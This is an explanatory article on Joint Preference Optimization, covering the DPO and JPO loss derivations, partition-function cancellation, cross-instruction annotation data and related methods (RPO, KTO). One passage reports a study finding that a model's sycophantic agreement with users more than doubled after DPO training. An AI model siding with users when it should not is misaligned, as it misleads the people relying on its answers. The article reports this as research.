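# Joint Preference Optimization (JPO): training language models on comparisons across different instructions

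## Background: how DPO learns from two answers to one instruction

Joint Preference Optimization (JPO) is a method for training language models on judgements about which responses are better. A group at the University of California, Los Angeles, and the University of Washington proposed it in 2024, and the published paper is *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges* (Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues, 2025). Annotators usually compare two responses to the same instruction; JPO adds comparisons between responses to different instructions. It modifies an earlier method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), whose derivation includes a step that works only when both responses answer the same instruction.

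### From a raw model to preference data

A language model fresh from pretraining continues text, and it does not reliably do what a user asks. Bansal and colleagues describe the usual remedy as a sequence of four steps. Developers collect instructions with example responses, which people write or another model generates. They train the model to imitate those responses, a stage called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Then they gather preferences, and finally they run an algorithm that shifts the model towards the responses that annotators preferred. (Much of the literature says "prompt" and "completion" for instruction and response.)

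Preference training measures changes in the model against a frozen copy called the reference model, usually the SFT model. The *DPO Trainer* in TRL, Hugging Face's widely used training library, uses the starting model as the reference unless the user supplies another.

The preferences are normally conditional, meaning that the annotator compares two responses to the same instruction. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a request for a list of four fruits other than apple. One response is "Apple, Orange, Banana, Grape" and the other is "Orange, Blueberry, Kiwi, Banana". The annotator picks the second because the first includes apple. Annotators may also declare a tie, but DPO cannot train on ties because it needs a chosen response and a rejected one.

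### From comparisons to rewards

A comparison yields a winner, while training needs a quantity to increase. The standard bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 whose original purpose, as Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, recall, was close to ranking sports teams. Each competitor has a hidden positive strength, and the chance that one beats another is its strength divided by the sum of the two. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) then writes each strength as e raised to a score r. For language models that score is the reward of a response R to an instruction I, and the formula becomes

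P(R₁ beats R₂ | I) = σ( r(I, R₁) − r(I, R₂) ), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a reward higher by 1 gives about 73%, and a reward higher by 2 gives about 88%. The prediction depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding ten to both doesn't change it.

Sun and colleagues explain that using this formula to describe human annotators means assuming that every response has a fixed true value, that each annotator adds a personal bias to it, and that the difference between the biases on two responses follows a logistic distribution. A normal distribution would give a slightly different formula, Thurstone's model. They attribute the preference for the logistic version to better fit and easier mathematics, so choosing it doesn't imply anything deep about human judgement.

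Before DPO, developers fitted a separate reward model to the comparisons and then used reinforcement learning to make the language model score well on it. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) called that procedure complex and often unstable, and showed how to train the language model directly on the comparisons.

### Deriving the DPO loss

DPO starts from the same goal as the reinforcement learning it replaces. Let p(R | I) be the probability that the model gives response R to instruction I, and p_ref(R | I) the same probability under the reference model. The goal is the model p that maximises

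average of r(I, R) − β · KL( p ‖ p_ref ),

where the average runs over instructions in the dataset and over responses that p itself produces. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from the reference model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log( p(R | I) / p_ref(R | I) ) over the responses p produces. It is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise. The constant β sets the price of drifting: a large β keeps the model close to where it started.

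Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, of a course on post-training, solves this problem line by line. Both terms are averages over the same responses, so they combine into one. Dividing by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation of the average of

log( p(R | I) / ( p_ref(R | I) · exp(r(I, R)/β) ) ).

This would itself be a KL divergence if the denominator were a probability distribution. It is not quite one. Multiplying each reference probability by exp(r/β) favours high-reward responses, but the results no longer sum to 1. The repair is to divide by their sum,

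Z(I) = Σ p_ref(R | I) · exp(r(I, R)/β), summed over every possible response R.

This sum is the partition function. After the division, the quantity to minimise is a true KL divergence minus log Z(I), and log Z(I) does not depend on p. The divergence reaches its minimum, zero, when p equals the normalised distribution, so the best model is

p*(R | I) = p_ref(R | I) · exp(r(I, R)/β) / Z(I).

Suppose the two fruit lists above are the only possible responses. The reference model gives the faulty list probability 0.8 and the correct one 0.2, their rewards are 0 and 1, and β is 0.5. The reweighted values are 0.8 and 0.2 · e² ≈ 1.48, so Z is about 2.28, and the best model gives the faulty list probability 0.35 and the correct one 0.65. The correct list is now more likely, but the penalty keeps its probability below 1.

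For a real language model nobody can compute Z(I), because the sum covers every text the model could write. Rafailov and colleagues got around this by solving the formula for the reward:

r(I, R) = β · log( p*(R | I) / p_ref(R | I) ) + β · log Z(I).

The logarithm in the first term is the log-ratio, which is positive when the trained model assigns a response a higher probability than the reference model does. In the invented case, β times the log-ratio is 0.59 for the correct list and −0.41 for the faulty one. Adding β log Z(I), which is 0.41, gives the original rewards of 1 and 0.

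Now put this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula. The difference between two rewards is

β · log( p*(R₁ | I) / p_ref(R₁ | I) ) + β · log Z(I) − β · log( p*(R₂ | I) / p_ref(R₂ | I) ) − β · log Z(I).

The two Z terms are the same number with opposite signs, and they cancel. What remains contains only probabilities that a computer can read off the two models. Write p_θ for the model in training, R_w for the chosen response and R_l for the rejected one. Asking for the model that makes the annotators' choices most probable gives the DPO loss:

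L_DPO = −average of log σ( β · log( p_θ(R_w | I) / p_ref(R_w | I) ) − β · log( p_θ(R_l | I) / p_ref(R_l | I) ) ).

Bansal and colleagues print the expression without the leading minus sign while describing it as something to minimise; the minus sign belongs there.

Each training step pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected response down. The push is strongest on pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order, and it weakens as the margin grows. Lambert points out that because the loss depends only on the margin, the chosen response can also become less probable, as long as the rejected one falls faster. According to Hugging Face, the margin typically widens in practice because the rejected response becomes less probable.

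### DPO in current practice

DPO remains a common stage in the training of open models, usually followed by reinforcement learning. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect training data, lists SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning as the three usual ingredients of post-training. The OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 models went through them in that order, according to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026). For 125,000 of OLMo 3's pairs, a large model wrote the chosen response and a far smaller one wrote the rejected response, so model size determined the preference instead of an annotator. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model's rate of sycophantic agreement, siding with the user when it should not, more than doubled at the DPO stage. Training on that kind of pair produced more sycophantic agreement than training on pairs that a GPT model had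 judged. *Limite 1B* (November 2026), a technical report, describes a single pass of a DPO variant that corrects for response length, after the model had learned from a stronger teacher.

Lambert thinks DPO produces a solid model but not the best one, and that most large laboratories have the engineers to run other methods that can produce better models. A better DPO would therefore matter most to developers who want a simple training method.

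### Why both responses must answer the same instruction

Hugging Face's documentation defines DPO's data as pairs of completions to the same prompt. The Bradley–Terry model does not impose this. Sun and colleagues treat each instruction–response pair as a player and observe that two players need not share a prompt to meet. The restriction enters with DPO's substitution for the reward. If R₁ answers I₁ and R₂ answers a different instruction I₂, the difference in rewards is

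β · log( p*(R₁ | I₁) / p_ref(R₁ | I₁) ) − β · log( p*(R₂ | I₂) / p_ref(R₂ | I₂) ) + β · log( Z(I₁) / Z(I₂) ),

and the last term stays. It can be large enough to reverse a verdict. Return to the invented case and add a second instruction that asks for any four fruits. Both lists are now fine, so let each have a reward of 1.2. The best model has no reason to favour either, its probabilities equal the reference model's, and both log-ratios are zero. The whole reward sits in β log Z. Compare the correct list under the first instruction (reward 1) with either list under the second (reward 1.2). By the rewards, the first should win about 45% of the time. By the log-ratios alone, 0.59 against 0, it should win about 64% of the time.

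A log-ratio measures improvement over the reference model, and Z(I) reflects how well the reference model already did on that instruction. Z(I) cancels when both responses answer the same instruction. It doesn't cancel when the instructions differ, so by log-ratio alone, a middling response to an instruction the reference model handled badly can outscore an excellent response to one it already handled well.

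The same problem arises when training models on images. Some methods keep the text fixed, swap the image and apply the DPO loss to the two cases, so the context differs between the two sides. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies*, show that the two partition functions then do not cancel, leaving a ratio that these methods ignore. They call the result a biased proxy objective, in which an uncontrolled offset shifts the decision boundary for each training example. They instead place both images in one shared context and tell the model which one to answer about, which makes the partition functions equal again. The algebra is beyond dispute, but how much the missing term hurts is less clear. Although their method had the best overall results on five benchmarks, it also adds other training terms, so that result alone does not isolate the effect of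 omitting the ratio.

### What conditional preferences leave out

DPO takes less compute because Z(I) cancels. The cancellation also reflects a gap in the data, which doesn't show how answers to different instructions compare. Rafailov and colleagues prove that if the reward changes by an amount that depends only on the instruction, every conditional preference probability stays the same. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states the same result for reward models in general. A set of conditional preferences is therefore equally compatible with a reward that ranks all the answers about fruit above all the answers about beaches and with one that does the reverse.

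The public chatbot arena that Sun and colleagues use as an example collected more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 language models, enough to place them all on one scale. In conditional preference data, answers are compared only with other answers to the same instruction, and each instruction typically has two answers and one comparison. A neural network scores the answers to every instruction with the same weights, so it will produce some ordering across instructions, but no label shows whether that ordering is right.

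Bansal and colleagues illustrate the gap with a second comparison. One pair consists of the instruction to list four fruits and the response "Apple, Orange, Banana, Grape". The other asks for a list of beach activities and gets "wear sunscreen, don't litter". Their annotator prefers the first pair because it lists fruits as requested, while the second offers advice and no activities. The same fruit list lost when the user had ruled out apples. Under the conditional protocol, the fruit list would be compared only with another fruit list, and the sunscreen advice only with another reply about the beach. Either could win or lose its comparison, and the data would not show which of the two is better, although a person can easily tell. Bansal and colleagues liken this to a shopper preferring a careful review of a camera to a vague review of a film.

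A model may not need this information. In use, it receives one instruction and chooses among responses to it. If the reward for every response to an instruction rises by the same amount, the numerator in the formula for p* and the sum Z(I) grow by the same factor, so the best model does not change. Knowing that fruit requests get better answers than beach requests therefore does not change how the model should answer either kind. If comparisons across instructions help, they must do so indirectly, by teaching the network more about what separates a response that does what the user asked from one that does not.

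## Collecting preferences across different instructions

Bansal and colleagues collected comparisons across instructions using two public datasets that other groups had built for conditional preferences. TL;DR consists of Reddit posts with short summaries, so the task is always to summarize a post. Anthropic-Helpful consists of requests to a chat assistant on varied topics, from children's naps to the origin of ice cream. After removing duplicate instructions, the researchers had 11,800 instructions from TL;DR and 12,800 from Anthropic-Helpful, each with two responses.

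Comparing those two responses gives the conditional data. For the joint data, the researchers kept one randomly chosen response per instruction and matched each instruction–response pair with another from the same dataset, so a summary is always compared with a summary of a different post. The annotator decides which response better answers its own instruction, or declares a tie. Each dataset yields as many joint comparisons as conditional ones.

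### The judges and what they cost

GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model whose output cost a fiftieth as much as GPT-4's, made most of the judgements, including all those used for training. Its prompt listed accuracy, coherence and harmlessness as criteria and allowed only two answers, with no option for a tie. The researchers ran every comparison twice, swapping the order of the candidates, and recorded a tie whenever the preferred candidate changed with the order. About 50,000 comparisons cost $100.

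The decisive comparisons, those with a winner, were about as common under either protocol:

| Dataset | Instructions | Decisive, same instruction | Decisive, different instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | 11,800 | 7,200 (61%) | 7,700 (65%) |
| Anthropic-Helpful | 12,800 | 9,400 (73%) | 8,500 (66%) |

Swapping the order of the candidates catches a judge that always favours the first one, but not a judge that answers at random, which would pick the same winner both times in half the cases. Choosing the same winner in both orders is therefore weaker evidence of a real preference than it may seem.

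The wording of the joint question may also matter. Bansal and colleagues describe the question as which response better answers its corresponding instruction. But the wording in their printed prompt is "which response is better", and the prompt brings in the instruction mainly through the accuracy criterion, which requires an output to be factually consistent with it. A model could follow that prompt and still favour a better-written response over one that better answers its instruction.

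Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, judged another 2,000 comparisons for $720. They had passed a qualification exam and could choose "equal". Each comparison cost 36 cents, about 180 times the price of the model's judgement. Since the workers earned more than $18 an hour, they spent at most 72 seconds on each comparison on average, which is little time to read two Reddit posts and two summaries.

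### What the protocol saves

Joint comparisons need no new responses, which are usually harder and more expensive to collect than judgements. They also don't need two responses to each instruction. Bansal and colleagues give the example of Kalamang, an endangered language in which even one good response may be hard to find.

The number of possible comparisons also grows with the square of the dataset's size, since n instruction–response pairs can be matched in n(n − 1)/2 ways. The 11,800 pairs in TL;DR allow about 70 million comparisons, whereas conditional comparison of the original data gives 11,800.

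Collecting all of these 70 million comparisons would cost about $140,000 at GPT-3.5-Turbo's price, and the experiment sampled roughly one in 5,900 of them. If the responses can be ranked from best to worst, most of the comparisons would also be redundant, because if X beats Y and Y beats Z, then X also beats Z. With an error-free judge, an efficient sorting procedure would need on the order of 160,000 comparisons to rank all 11,800 responses.

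The choice of which comparisons to collect therefore matters, but Bansal and colleagues leave it to future work. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) tests several ways of choosing comparisons for training separate reward models. The most reliable was D-optimality, a long-established statistical criterion that selects the comparisons expected to give the most precise estimates of the model's parameters. In most cases, the reward models also learned more efficiently from comparisons across prompts than from comparisons within one prompt. JPO doesn't train a separate reward model, so the result may not apply to it.

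### Why rankings and not ratings

Annotators could instead rate each response on its own, say from 1 to 7, and the scores could then be compared across instructions. This would take less work, since 11,800 ratings would cover all 70 million pairs. Bansal and colleagues object that ratings can contradict rankings, and that two responses with the same score yield no preference.

Both objections rest on an earlier study by members of the same group, *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023). A small language model wrote five responses to each of 5,200 instructions. GPT-3.5-Turbo rated the responses individually and, separately, compared them in pairs. Crowd workers did both tasks on a smaller sample. The researchers converted the ratings into pairwise preferences, with the higher score winning and equal scores tying. These matched the direct comparisons in only 42% of 42,000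 cases for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 41% of 500 for the crowd workers.

Ties account for most of that gap. Ratings produced ties in 57% of the model's comparisons, against 47% for direct rankings; for people, the figures were 41% and 31%. The two methods gave opposite winners in 9% of the model's comparisons and 14% of people's. In the remaining disagreements, one method gave a winner and the other a tie. The study is therefore good evidence that rankings yield more usable comparisons, but weaker evidence that ratings pick the wrong winner. It compared only responses to the same instruction, so it doesn't show how well ratings would work across instructions, where they would save the most.

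The choice between ratings and rankings also affected how good a trained model appeared. Bansal, Dang and Grover used reward models to pick the best of 64 responses. When people judged the results by ranking, the reward model trained on rankings improved the win rate by 11.2 points and the one trained on ratings improved it by 5.3. When people judged by rating, the gains were 4.3 points for the model trained on rankings and 5 for the one trained on ratings. This is another reason rankings suited the JPO experiments, which also score models by direct comparison.

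### How far people agree

Bansal and colleagues measured agreement between human annotators, and between humans and GPT-3.5-Turbo:

| Dataset and protocol | Human–human | Human–AI |
|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, same instruction | 69% | 63% |
| Anthropic-Helpful, same instruction | 70.1% | 72% |
| TL;DR, different instructions | 62% | 60% |
| Anthropic-Helpful, different instructions | 68.8% | 71% |

The JPO paper reports average human agreement of 68% on joint comparisons, but the two figures in its table average 65.4%. The lower number is almost certainly right, because the paper's overall human average of 67.5% matches the average of the four table entries and would be nearly 69% if the joint average were 68%. People therefore agreed about four percentage points less often when the instructions differed, and most of the drop came from TL;DR.

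The significance of these agreement figures depends on how they were scored. Bansal, Dang and Grover gave full credit for identical verdicts and half credit when only one side called a tie. If the JPO study used the same rule, two people answering at random, each calling a tie 30% of the time, would score about 55%, so 62% on summaries would be modest agreement.

The drop is also the opposite of what one theory predicts. Sun and colleagues assume that annotators make fewer mistakes when two responses differ more in quality. Two responses from one model to the same prompt tend to be similar in quality, while responses to different prompts usually differ more. They prove that, under fairly general conditions, cross-prompt comparisons should on average get more accurate labels. Their experiments fit the theory. Across six language models and two datasets, reward models trained on 40,000 cross-prompt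 comparisons did better than those trained on 40,000 same-prompt ones. The advantage was largest when the responses to each prompt were similar.

The annotator in those experiments was another reward model with artificial noise added. For the same gap in quality, it was no less accurate when comparing responses across prompts than within one prompt. People comparing across prompts have to read a second instruction and judge each response by a different standard. The human figures suggest that this difficulty can outweigh the benefit of a wider gap in quality.

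### What joint comparisons add

Annotators had also compared every response in the joint data with the other response to the same instruction. Bansal and colleagues used these conditional judgements to see how they relate to the joint ones. They averaged the results over both datasets and over human and AI annotators.

In some joint comparisons, both responses had won their conditional comparisons or both had lost. Conditional data can't rank such a pair, but annotators preferred one response in 71% of these cases. For example, one user's dog scratches a lot but has no fleas. Response A says there are many possible causes and recommends a vet, while response B guesses that the cause is dry skin and suggests a bath. The annotator preferred A. Another user wants a chili recipe. Response C asks what kind of chili, while response D declines, citing a lack of cooking experience, but then says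 it is programmed to answer questions about cooking. The annotator preferred C. In a joint comparison of the two losing responses, B beat D because it at least answered the user's question.

Other joint comparisons paired a response that had won its conditional comparison with one that had lost. The earlier winner usually won again, but the earlier loser won in 19% of cases, and 28% were ties. In one reversal, the annotator compared summaries of two different posts. The first summary, of a post by an atheist attracted to a devout Christian, had won its conditional comparison for being complete. The second, of a complaint about a fiancé who never gives presents, had lost to a version that was easier to read. The annotator preferred the second because it gave a fuller picture of the poster's feelings.

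### Whether the reversals show that preferences depend on context

Bansal and colleagues conclude from the reversals that people's preferences depend on the context of the comparison. They do not consider a simpler explanation, so this report's argument against their conclusion is inferred from their figures, not taken from a published finding.

Suppose every response has a fixed quality score. The two responses to one instruction score 3 and 2, and the two responses to another score 9 and 8. Under conditional ranking, the annotator chooses the 3 over the 2 and rejects the 8 in favor of the 9. In a joint comparison, the rejected 8 beats the chosen 3. These results are consistent because "chosen" only means better than the one alternative.

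Reversals should be common even if no instruction gets better answers than any other. Suppose two instructions have two responses each, and all four scores come from the same distribution. A reversal, in which the loser from the second instruction beats the winner from the first, happens only if both responses to the second are better than both responses to the first. The best two of the four responses can be any of six equally likely pairs, and only one of those pairs produces a reversal. If perfect annotators judged every response on a single scale, one comparison in six, or 17%, would therefore be a reversal. The rate rises to about 27% if average quality varies between instructions as much as quality varies within them and scores follow a bell curve. The observed rate of 19%, or 27% of the comparisons that had a winner, can therefore be explained without assuming that preferences depend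 on context. The 28% of comparisons that ended in ties aren't evidence of such dependence either, since responses of similar quality would also tie on a single scale.

A direct test of whether annotators' judgements fit a single scale would compare two responses to one instruction, A and B, each with the same third response, written for a different instruction. If annotators prefer A to B, but B beats the third response more often than A does, and by more than annotator error can explain, then their judgements don't fit a single scale.

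*Peering Through Preferences* offers somewhat better evidence that context matters. In an additional experiment, annotators rated two responses side by side instead of singly. These ratings implied a different order from the single ratings in 58% of 500 comparisons, although the responses and the scale were the same. Ties and ordinary inconsistency probably explain part of this, but the study did not report how often people give the same response the same rating twice when rating singly.

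Joint comparisons are useful however this question is settled. *Reviving The Classics* justifies them by assuming such a single scale, which makes answers to different prompts comparable. On that view, the dog and chili comparison is valuable because it helps place B and D on the scale.

### Instructions that are hard to compare

Some pairs of responses can't be sensibly compared. Bansal and colleagues give the example of one user who asks how to cook fried rice and another who asks how to steal a neighbour's wifi. An annotator comparing the two responses must weigh helpfulness against harmlessness, with no agreed way to do so. Bansal and colleagues expect annotators to fall back on a general bias towards one or the other, and suggest measuring how similar two instructions are before deciding whether to compare their responses.

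Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024) had already introduced a similar method in *Relative Preference Optimization*. It contrasts the preferred response to one prompt with the rejected response to another, weighting each contrast in proportion to exp(−d/τ). Here d is the distance in meaning between the two prompts, measured by a separate language model, and τ sets how quickly the weight falls as d grows. With τ at 0.5, a pair of prompts at distance 0.1 gets about five times the weight of a pair at distance 0.9. The model can therefore learn from comparing a response about photosynthesis with one about sunlight and plant growth, while comparisons between unrelated prompts have little effect on training.

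No annotator checks these contrasts. The method assumes that a response preferred for one prompt is better than a response rejected for another. In the JPO data, annotators confirmed that assumption in only about half of cases. Those cases were matched at random, and the assumption may hold more often for closely related prompts.

People agreed less on joint comparisons in TL;DR, where the task is always the same, than in Anthropic-Helpful, where the requests vary far more. The effort of reading two long posts may have affected agreement more than how much the tasks differed.

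Another difficulty is that the instruction affects how good the response can be. Lee, Lee and Chang (2026), in *Instruction Quality Matters*, sorted 1,500 instructions by qualities such as clarity and completeness, had one language model answer each several times, and scored the answers with a reward model. For the better instructions, both the best and the worst answers scored higher. Rewriting the poor instructions also raised the scores. The scores come from a model, not people, but they fit the invented example above, in which the worse answer to one instruction beats the better answer to another.

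A joint preference can therefore reflect the clarity of the user's request as well as the quality of the model's response. A similarity filter would not remove this effect, because it would still match a vague request for a recipe with a precise one, and the answer to the precise request would have an advantage.

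## The training objective and its instruction term

JPO learns from a joint preference by treating an instruction and its response as one text. A language model gives any text a probability by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens (words or parts of words), so it can score an instruction as well as a response. Write p(I, R) for the probability of instruction I followed by response R. For a chosen pair (I_w, R_w) and a rejected pair (I_l, R_l), the loss is

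L_JPO = −average of log σ( β · log( p_θ(I_w, R_w) / p_ref(I_w, R_w) ) − β · log( p_θ(I_l, R_l) / p_ref(I_l, R_l) ) ).

This is the DPO loss with joint probabilities in place of conditional ones. Bansal and colleagues again omit the leading minus sign. Without it, minimising the expression would push the model towards the rejected pairs.

Because p(I, R) = p(I) · p(R | I), each log-ratio splits into a response log-ratio and an instruction log-ratio:

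log( p_θ(I, R) / p_ref(I, R) ) = log( p_θ(R | I) / p_ref(R | I) ) + log( p_θ(I) / p_ref(I) ).

The instruction term is β times the chosen pair's instruction log-ratio minus β times the rejected pair's. It measures change from the reference model, so an instruction gets no advantage from being short or common. The term is zero at the start of training because the model being trained is identical to the reference model.

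If both responses answer the same instruction I, the margin inside σ is

β · [ log( p_θ(R_w | I) / p_ref(R_w | I) ) + log( p_θ(I) / p_ref(I) ) ] − β · [ log( p_θ(R_l | I) / p_ref(R_l | I) ) + log( p_θ(I) / p_ref(I) ) ].

In a conditional comparison, both responses share an instruction, so the instruction log-ratio appears once with each sign and cancels, which leaves DPO's margin. JPO's loss therefore equals DPO's on these comparisons, whatever the model's parameters. One training run can mix conditional and joint comparisons, as the main experiments did, and the instruction term affects only the joint ones.

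### A worked example

Let β be 0.1, the value in the main experiments. Suppose the response log-ratios are +2 for the chosen pair and −1 for the rejected pair, and the instruction log-ratios are +0.5 and −0.5. The joint log-ratios are then 2.5 and −1.5, the margin is 0.1 × 4 = 0.4, and the loss is −log σ(0.4) = 0.513. The table compares this loss with the losses for the same responses without an instruction term and with the instruction log-ratios swapped.

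| Instruction log-ratios (chosen, rejected) | Margin | Loss | Strength of the push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 0.3 | 0.554 | 0.426 |
| +0.5, −0.5 | 0.4 | 0.513 | 0.401 |
| −0.5, +0.5 | 0.2 | 0.598 | 0.450 |

The factor σ(−margin) scales how far a training step raises the probability of the chosen pair and lowers that of the rejected one.

When the instruction values are +0.5 for the chosen pair and −0.5 for the rejected pair, the model's instruction probabilities already favour the chosen pair, so training changes the response probabilities less. When the values are swapped, the chosen response won despite its instruction, so training changes the response probabilities more. The instruction term can therefore account for the advantage that a clear instruction gives its response.

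### Why the term belongs in the loss

Bansal and colleagues call the instruction probabilities a "correction factor" but do not derive them. The derivation below repeats the steps that lead to DPO.

When the instructions differ, DPO's substitution for the reward leaves β · [ log Z(I_w) − log Z(I_l) ] uncancelled. That happens because DPO's goal is set separately for each instruction, and each instruction gets its own partition function. Suppose instead that the model produces whole pairs, instruction included, and that the goal is to maximise

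average of r(I, R) − β · KL( p(I, R) ‖ p_ref(I, R) ).

The same algebra as before gives the best model:

p*(I, R) = p_ref(I, R) · exp(r(I, R)/β) / Z.

Here Z sums over every instruction and every response, so it is a single constant. Solving for the reward gives

r(I, R) = β · log( p*(I, R) / p_ref(I, R) ) + β · log Z.

The constant cancels between any two pairs, and putting the difference into the Bradley–Terry formula yields the JPO loss exactly.

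Summing p*(I, R) over all responses gives the probability of the instruction alone, p*(I) = p_ref(I) · Z(I) / Z. Dividing by it gives the conditional probability

p*(R | I) = p_ref(R | I) · exp(r(I, R)/β) / Z(I),

which is DPO's best model. The change of goal leaves the ideal responses as they were. The instruction log-ratio, meanwhile, becomes

log( p*(I) / p_ref(I) ) = log Z(I) − log Z.

The difference between two instruction log-ratios is therefore log Z(I_w) − log Z(I_l), which is the quantity missing from DPO.

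The two invented fruit instructions illustrate this. With β at 0.5, Z(I) is about 2.28 for "four fruits other than apple" and 11.02 for "any four fruits". If these are the only instructions and the reference model gives them equal probability, Z is the average of these two values, 6.65, and the best model gives the instructions probabilities of 17% and 83%. Multiplied by β, the instruction log-ratios are −0.54 and 0.25. The correct list under the first instruction scores 0.59 − 0.54 = 0.05, and either list under the second scores 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. The margin is −0.20, so the correct list should win 45% of the time, as the rewards imply. Using the response log-ratios alone gave 64%.

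### What the term costs

The derivation treats the model as if it generated its own instructions. Each training step on a joint comparison raises the probability of the chosen instruction and lowers that of the rejected one, as it does for the responses. But users write the instructions, and a chat assistant doesn't need to assign a higher probability to one request than to another.

Changing the probability of an instruction has no direct effect when the model is used, because the instruction is already given. It can affect responses indirectly, because the model uses the same weights to assign probabilities to instructions and responses. In summarization, a weight change that makes a Reddit post more probable may improve the summaries, worsen them or leave them unchanged.

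Length makes the problem worse for summarisation. A log-ratio sums contributions from every token, and a post is much longer than its summary. If each token of a 300-token post becomes 1% more probable, the log-ratio rises by about 3. For a 30-token summary, each token would have to become about 10% more probable to produce the same rise. The model could lower the loss considerably by learning which posts tended to win, without writing better summaries. Training made ten passes over the TL;DR comparisons, which gave the model ample opportunity to memorise this, although nobody has reported measuring whether it did.

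The joint data cannot separate the effect of the instruction from that of the response. Each instruction appears with a single response, so the loss depends only on the sum of their log-ratios. In the conditional comparisons, both responses share the same instruction, so the instruction term cancels and only changes to the response probabilities can lower the loss. This is a good reason to train on both kinds of data.

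A separate reward model would avoid the difficulty because it scores each instruction-response pair directly and needs no partition function. JPO needs the instruction term because it learns from joint preferences without a reward model. Bansal and colleagues mention the reward-model option in the first version of their paper, which calls the objective DOVE.

### Whether the released code includes it

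It is unclear whether the experiments used the loss as printed. Bansal and colleagues report taking their DPO code from TRL. According to Hugging Face's documentation, the current version of that code takes one prompt per example and leaves the prompt's tokens out of the loss.

A joint comparison has two prompts, so the researchers must have adapted either the code or the data. They could have given each response its own prompt and scored only the responses, which would leave out the instruction term. Or they could have left the prompt empty and treated each instruction and response as one completion, which would include the instruction term. The paper does not specify which they did. Their model page on Hugging Face links to the code repository but gives no details of the loss.

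If the code scored only responses, the results would still be evidence about training on joint comparisons, but they would not test the objective in the paper. The model would also have been trained on comparisons it could not fully satisfy. In the fruit example, both answers to the easier instruction should score higher than either answer to the harder one, but their probabilities already sum to 1, so they cannot both rise. A real model can lower the loss by taking probability from the many responses that never appear in the data, but that would distort its choice among responses. Either counting the instruction tokens in the loss or training both versions on the same data would settle the question.

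### Relative Preference Optimization

Relative Preference Optimization (RPO), the earlier method that weights contrasts by how similar two prompts are, scores only responses. During training, the computer processes examples in small batches, and RPO compares each chosen response with every rejected response in the batch. For the chosen response to instruction i and the rejected response to instruction j, the margin is

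w_ij · β · [ log( p_θ(R_w,i | I_i) / p_ref(R_w,i | I_i) ) − log( p_θ(R_l,j | I_j) / p_ref(R_l,j | I_j) ) ].

The weights w_ij for each chosen response sum to 1, and the loss is the average of −log σ(margin) over all the contrasts. No instruction needs two responses in the data, because a chosen response to one instruction can be contrasted with a rejected response to another.

The formula in Yin and colleagues' method scores each response under its own instruction, so contrasts across instructions never directly train the model to avoid one question's bad answer when replying to another. Yet they motivate the method with the idea that a poor answer to one question about plants is also a poor answer to a related one. These contrasts also always push chosen responses up and rejected ones down, as in DPO. JPO can reverse that direction. For example, its joint comparison pushes up the dry-skin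 answer about the dog, even though that answer lost its conditional comparison.

RPO's margin omits the difference in log Z(I), as does DPO's substitution when applied across instructions. Yin and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that similar prompts should have similar partition functions and that dissimilar prompts get little weight. The fruit instructions are a counterexample to the first claim, because they differ by only three words but one partition function is nearly five times the other. The weight doesn't remove the error within a contrast either, because it shrinks the useful signal by the same factor. Yin and colleagues list the assumption of a constant Z as a limitation and suggest that a neural network could estimate Z for each prompt. At the ideal solution, JPO's instruction log-ratio provides log Z(I) for each prompt, up to an additive constant.

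A better defence of RPO, which they do not make, is that its labels come from comparisons within one instruction, and a log-ratio also measures a response against what the reference model would otherwise write for that instruction. In the earlier example, where the responses to one instruction score 3 and 2 and the responses to the other score 9 and 8, the 3 should gain probability and the 8 should lose it. RPO's contrast between the chosen 3 and the rejected 8 therefore correctly favours the 3, even though the 8 is the better response. Adding the log Z terms would turn this contrast into a false claim about absolute quality. The JPO annotators often failed to confirm RPO's assumption, but they were judging absolute quality, so their verdicts damage the method less than they seem to.

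On this account, a method needs the instruction term if its labels compare quality across instructions, as joint labels do, but can omit it if its labels are carried over from conditional comparisons.

Yin and colleagues' experiments fit this account but cannot confirm it. On 256 dialogue prompts, the model beat the dataset's preferred response 185 times after DPO, 175 times after RPO with equal weights, and 201 times after RPO with similarity weights. Omitting log Z(I) across unrelated prompts evidently did not ruin the model, and the 10-prompt gap between DPO and equally weighted RPO could easily be chance. Similarity weights may also help for reasons unrelated to the partition function, such as making the contrasts more informative.

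### Kahneman–Tversky Optimization

Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO) needs no pairs. Each response carries a label of good or bad. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, based it on prospect theory, in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described how people judge an outcome as a gain or loss relative to a reference point. Let s be a response's log-ratio and z₀ the reference point. With the default settings, the loss is

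The loss is 1 − σ( β · (s − z₀) ) for a good response and 1 − σ( β · (z₀ − s) ) for a bad one.

Training moves good responses above the reference point and bad ones below it. Developers can weight the two labels differently, for instance when good examples are scarce.

In the definition, z₀ is the KL divergence between the trained and reference models for a given instruction, which is the average log-ratio of the trained model's responses. The log-ratio of every response to an instruction contains the same log Z(I) term, so subtracting the average removes it. The difference measures how much better a response is than the model's average response to the same instruction.

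Computing that average would be slow because the model would have to write new responses throughout training. Ethayarajh and colleagues instead match each instruction in a small batch with the response to the next one, average the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs, and replace a negative result with zero. Every example in the batch then shares this reference point. The log Z(I) terms no longer cancel exactly, so using KTO in practice means assuming that one threshold works for different instructions. The estimate is deliberately rough, and Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend setting it to zero when the model has already been fine-tuned on the good responses.

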